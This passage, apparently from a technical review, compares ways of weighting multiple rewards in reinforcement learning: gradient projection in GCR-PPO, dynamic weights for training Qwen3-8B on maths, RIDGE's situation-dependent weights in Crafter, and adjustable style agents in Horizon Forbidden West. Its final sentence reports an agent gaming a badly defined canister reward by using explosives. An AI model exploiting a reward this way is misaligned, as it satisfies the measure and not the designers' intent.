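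g − (g·h / ‖h‖²)·h

which removes the opposing part. It leaves the task gradient alone. When two terms of the same class conflict, the program adjusts both.

Suppose the task gradient is (1, 0) and the regulariser's is (−3, 4). Their sum is (−2, 4), and following it makes the robot worse at the task. The projection changes the regulariser's gradient to (0, 4), so the sum becomes (1, 4) and following it improves the robot's performance on the task.

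Weights still matter for whatever is left. GCR-PPO divides all the advantages by one common number to preserve the ratios between terms. If the regulariser were a hundred times larger, the sum would be (1, 400). The regulariser would no longer oppose the task, but it would account for nearly all of the update. If the program also limited the length of the total gradient, as many do, the robot would learn the task very slowly.

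The sorting can also have drastic effects. If the courier robot has only two policies, anything that encourages careful driving directly opposes deliveries. If the designer classed the collision penalty as a regulariser, the projection would remove it completely, whatever its weight.

The researchers compared GCR-PPO with ordinary PPO on 13 simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs each. GCR-PPO had the higher average reward in ten tasks, and the difference was statistically significant in four of them. PPO was significantly better in one of the other three. GCR-PPO's gains tended to be larger when more pairs of terms conflicted. In the task with by far the most conflict, where a two-legged robot walks and moves its arms, the average reward was 23.5 with PPO and 33.1 with GCR-PPO.

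They also added goals such as a certain stride length or hip height to two humanoid tasks, running and throwing. The table gives the average change in reward relative to PPO, as a percentage of the mean of the two scores:

| Method | 13 standard tasks | Running | Throwing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCR-PPO without priorities | +4.8% | +30.5% | −65.0% |
| GCR-PPO | +4.6% | +79.7% | +2.6% |

The order of priority made no real difference on the standard tasks but helped a great deal on the two new ones, which the researchers designed themselves. Using separate critic outputs without the projection led to a change of +2.1% on the standard tasks and −12.0% on the new ones, so separate outputs alone brought little benefit. Resolving the conflicts lengthened training by up to 54%.

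### Weights that change during training

A fixed weight may waste effort on a reward that the model masters early. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to change the weights automatically. They mainly train Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems, with rewards of 0 or 1 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

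Their first method keeps the designer's weights but multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model offers a better compromise between the goals than earlier versions did. All answers in a training step share the same factor, so it can't change the balance between the rewards. With standard GRPO it should have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The GRPO results are still sometimes better and sometimes worse with the factor than without it, which probably indicates how much results vary between runs.

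The second method changes the weights themselves, starting from equal ones. After each step it multiplies a reward's weight by

exp(s·I), where I = ‖g‖² + g·(sum of the other rewards' gradients)

and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here g is the reward's own gradient and s is a step size. A reward gains weight if it still has a lot to teach the model or if learning it also helps with the others.

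The designer doesn't specify any preferences, but the formula is derived by choosing the weights that most improve the unweighted sum of the goals at the next step. This amounts to weighting each goal equally in its raw units.

The rule therefore amplifies differences in scale between rewards. Suppose two rewards have unrelated gradients of length 1, and s is 0.01. Their weights stay at 0.5 each. If someone multiplies the first reward by 10, its gradient becomes ten times longer and its I rises from 1 to 100. After one step, the first reward's weight rises to 0.73, although it would have to fall to 0.09 to restore the balance. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem because their rewards all have the same range.

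The table compares this method with equal fixed weights, averaged over the best compromises that each training run found:

| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length (tokens) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | fixed | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| GRPO | changing | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | fixed | 76.0% | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| REINFORCE | changing | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | fixed | 82.0% | 847 | 0.937 |
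| RLOO | changing | 82.0% | 701 | 0.980 |

The weight for conciseness quickly fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight shifted to accuracy. The answers still became shorter than with fixed weights. Lu and colleagues conclude that conciseness is easy to learn and needs less effort, much as Liu and colleagues found.

The other training settings may matter just as much, though. The tests of the first method used a different learning-rate schedule, and in them GRPO with fixed weights already produced answers of 650 to 701 tokens with 83.2% to 83.7% accuracy. One of those runs almost exactly matches the best GRPO result in the table. The researchers also report limited gains for two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell whenever their answers became shorter.

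### Weights that depend on the situation

People change their priorities as circumstances change. A hungry player in a survival game stops exploring and looks for food. Mohammed Shifan, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *RIDGE*, try to reproduce this in Crafter, a game with exploration, crafting and combat. They wrote a separate reward for each of four playing styles: Explorer, Survivor, Craftsman and Warrior. At every step, the program calculates a signal between 0 and 1 for each style, such as how close the nearest enemy is. It converts the signal into a raw weight,

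1 / (1 + exp(−α·k·(signal − b)))

and then divides the raw weights by their sum. The designer chooses k and b for each style, and α controls how abruptly the weights change.

For example, suppose α·k is 10 and b is 0.5 for every style. If the Survivor signal is 0.9 because the agent is starving, and the other signals are 0.2, Survivor gets 87% of the weight and the others about 4% each.

Changing the weights during a game could make a critic's predictions of the total reward inaccurate. RIDGE therefore gives the critic a separate output for each style, since the definition of each style's reward never changes, and applies the weights to the advantages. Mohammed Shifan and colleagues cite a 2026 satellite scheduling experiment as a warning about changing weights. Nearly constant weights achieved 342 megabits per second, while carefully tuned changing weights achieved only 103.

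Two early achievements in Crafter are making a wooden pickaxe and making a wooden sword. Averaged over three training runs, the success rates were:

| Agent | Pickaxe | Sword |
|---|---|---|
| Craftsman | 70% | 16% |
| Warrior | 12% | 79% |
| RIDGE | 32% | 26% |

The researchers emphasise that only RIDGE makes both at a substantial rate. But a designer who used the Craftsman for half the games and the Warrior for the other half would get 41% and 47.5%, both higher than RIDGE's rates. RIDGE's advantages are that it needs one training run instead of two and can change style within a game.

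Agents with equal, constant weights scored roughly 30% to 50% lower overall than agents whose weights changed with the situation. Mohammed Shifan and colleagues take this as evidence for changing the weights. But they didn't test any other constant weights, so well-chosen constant weights might have done as well as changing ones.

The weights add up to 1, but the rewards they multiply can still have different scales. Survivor had an average weight of only about 8%, yet the agent learned to sleep when its energy was low in 66% of games. The researchers attribute this to Survivor's weight rising sharply when the agent is in trouble. Its rewards may also be larger. When the researchers trained an agent on the Survivor reward alone, the critic's errors were about ten times those of RIDGE, which could mean the returns were larger too.

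### Weights chosen after training

Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, postpone the decision. Their agents earn

r = task reward + θ₁·r₁ + ... + θ_N·r_N

where each r is the reward for one style and each θ its weight. As in MultiGAIL, the agent receives the weights as inputs, so a user can change them after training.

The main test used Horizon Forbidden West, a commercial game in which the heroine fights animal-like machines with eight kinds of weapon. The researchers trained one agent with 18 style weights. In most training episodes, one style had a randomly chosen weight and the rest had none. They also reused each recorded moment of play by recalculating its reward under four other sets of weights. Without this step, both the win rate and the agent's response to style requests fell significantly.

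The researchers trained specialist agents for five of the more difficult styles and compared them with the adjustable agent. The style score is the share of damage that the agent inflicts in the requested way or, for the last style, the share of the machine's canisters that it removes:

| Style | Style score (adjustable, specialist) | Win rate (adjustable, specialist) |
|---|---|---|
| Melee | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.83, 0.86 |
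| Traps | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.92, 0.95 |
| Icestorm Boltblaster (a weapon) | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.91 |
| Shock damage | 0.41, 0.56 | 0.99, 0.71 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.96, 0.65 |

For the first three styles, the adjustable agent is only slightly worse than the specialists. For shock damage, the specialist follows the style more closely but loses far more fights, so the two agents balance style and winning differently. The canister specialist is worse than the adjustable agent on both measures. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising many styles helps the agent explore and learn the game better.

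The agent also handled requests it had rarely practised. When the researchers asked for a weapon and a type of ammunition at once, the requested weapon did the most damage in 15 of 16 combinations, and the requested ammunition did in 12. When they changed the requested weapon during a fight, the agent responded in less than a second on average.

Changing an agent's style still lowers its performance. As the melee weight rises, the win rate drops from nearly 1 to 0.4. In Gran Turismo, penalties for tyre wear or fuel use let the agent drive up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but add two to three seconds to each lap. A negative weight on tyre wear proved unexpectedly useful for making the car drift through corners.

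The designers still have to choose a range for each weight before training, and the same setting can have different effects for different styles. Capobianco and colleagues therefore plot the win rate against the style score across each weight's range. A user can then choose the result they want and read the corresponding weight from the plot.

But changing the weight can't fix a badly defined style reward. The agent earned the reward for removing parts whether it detached or destroyed them, so it learned to use explosives.
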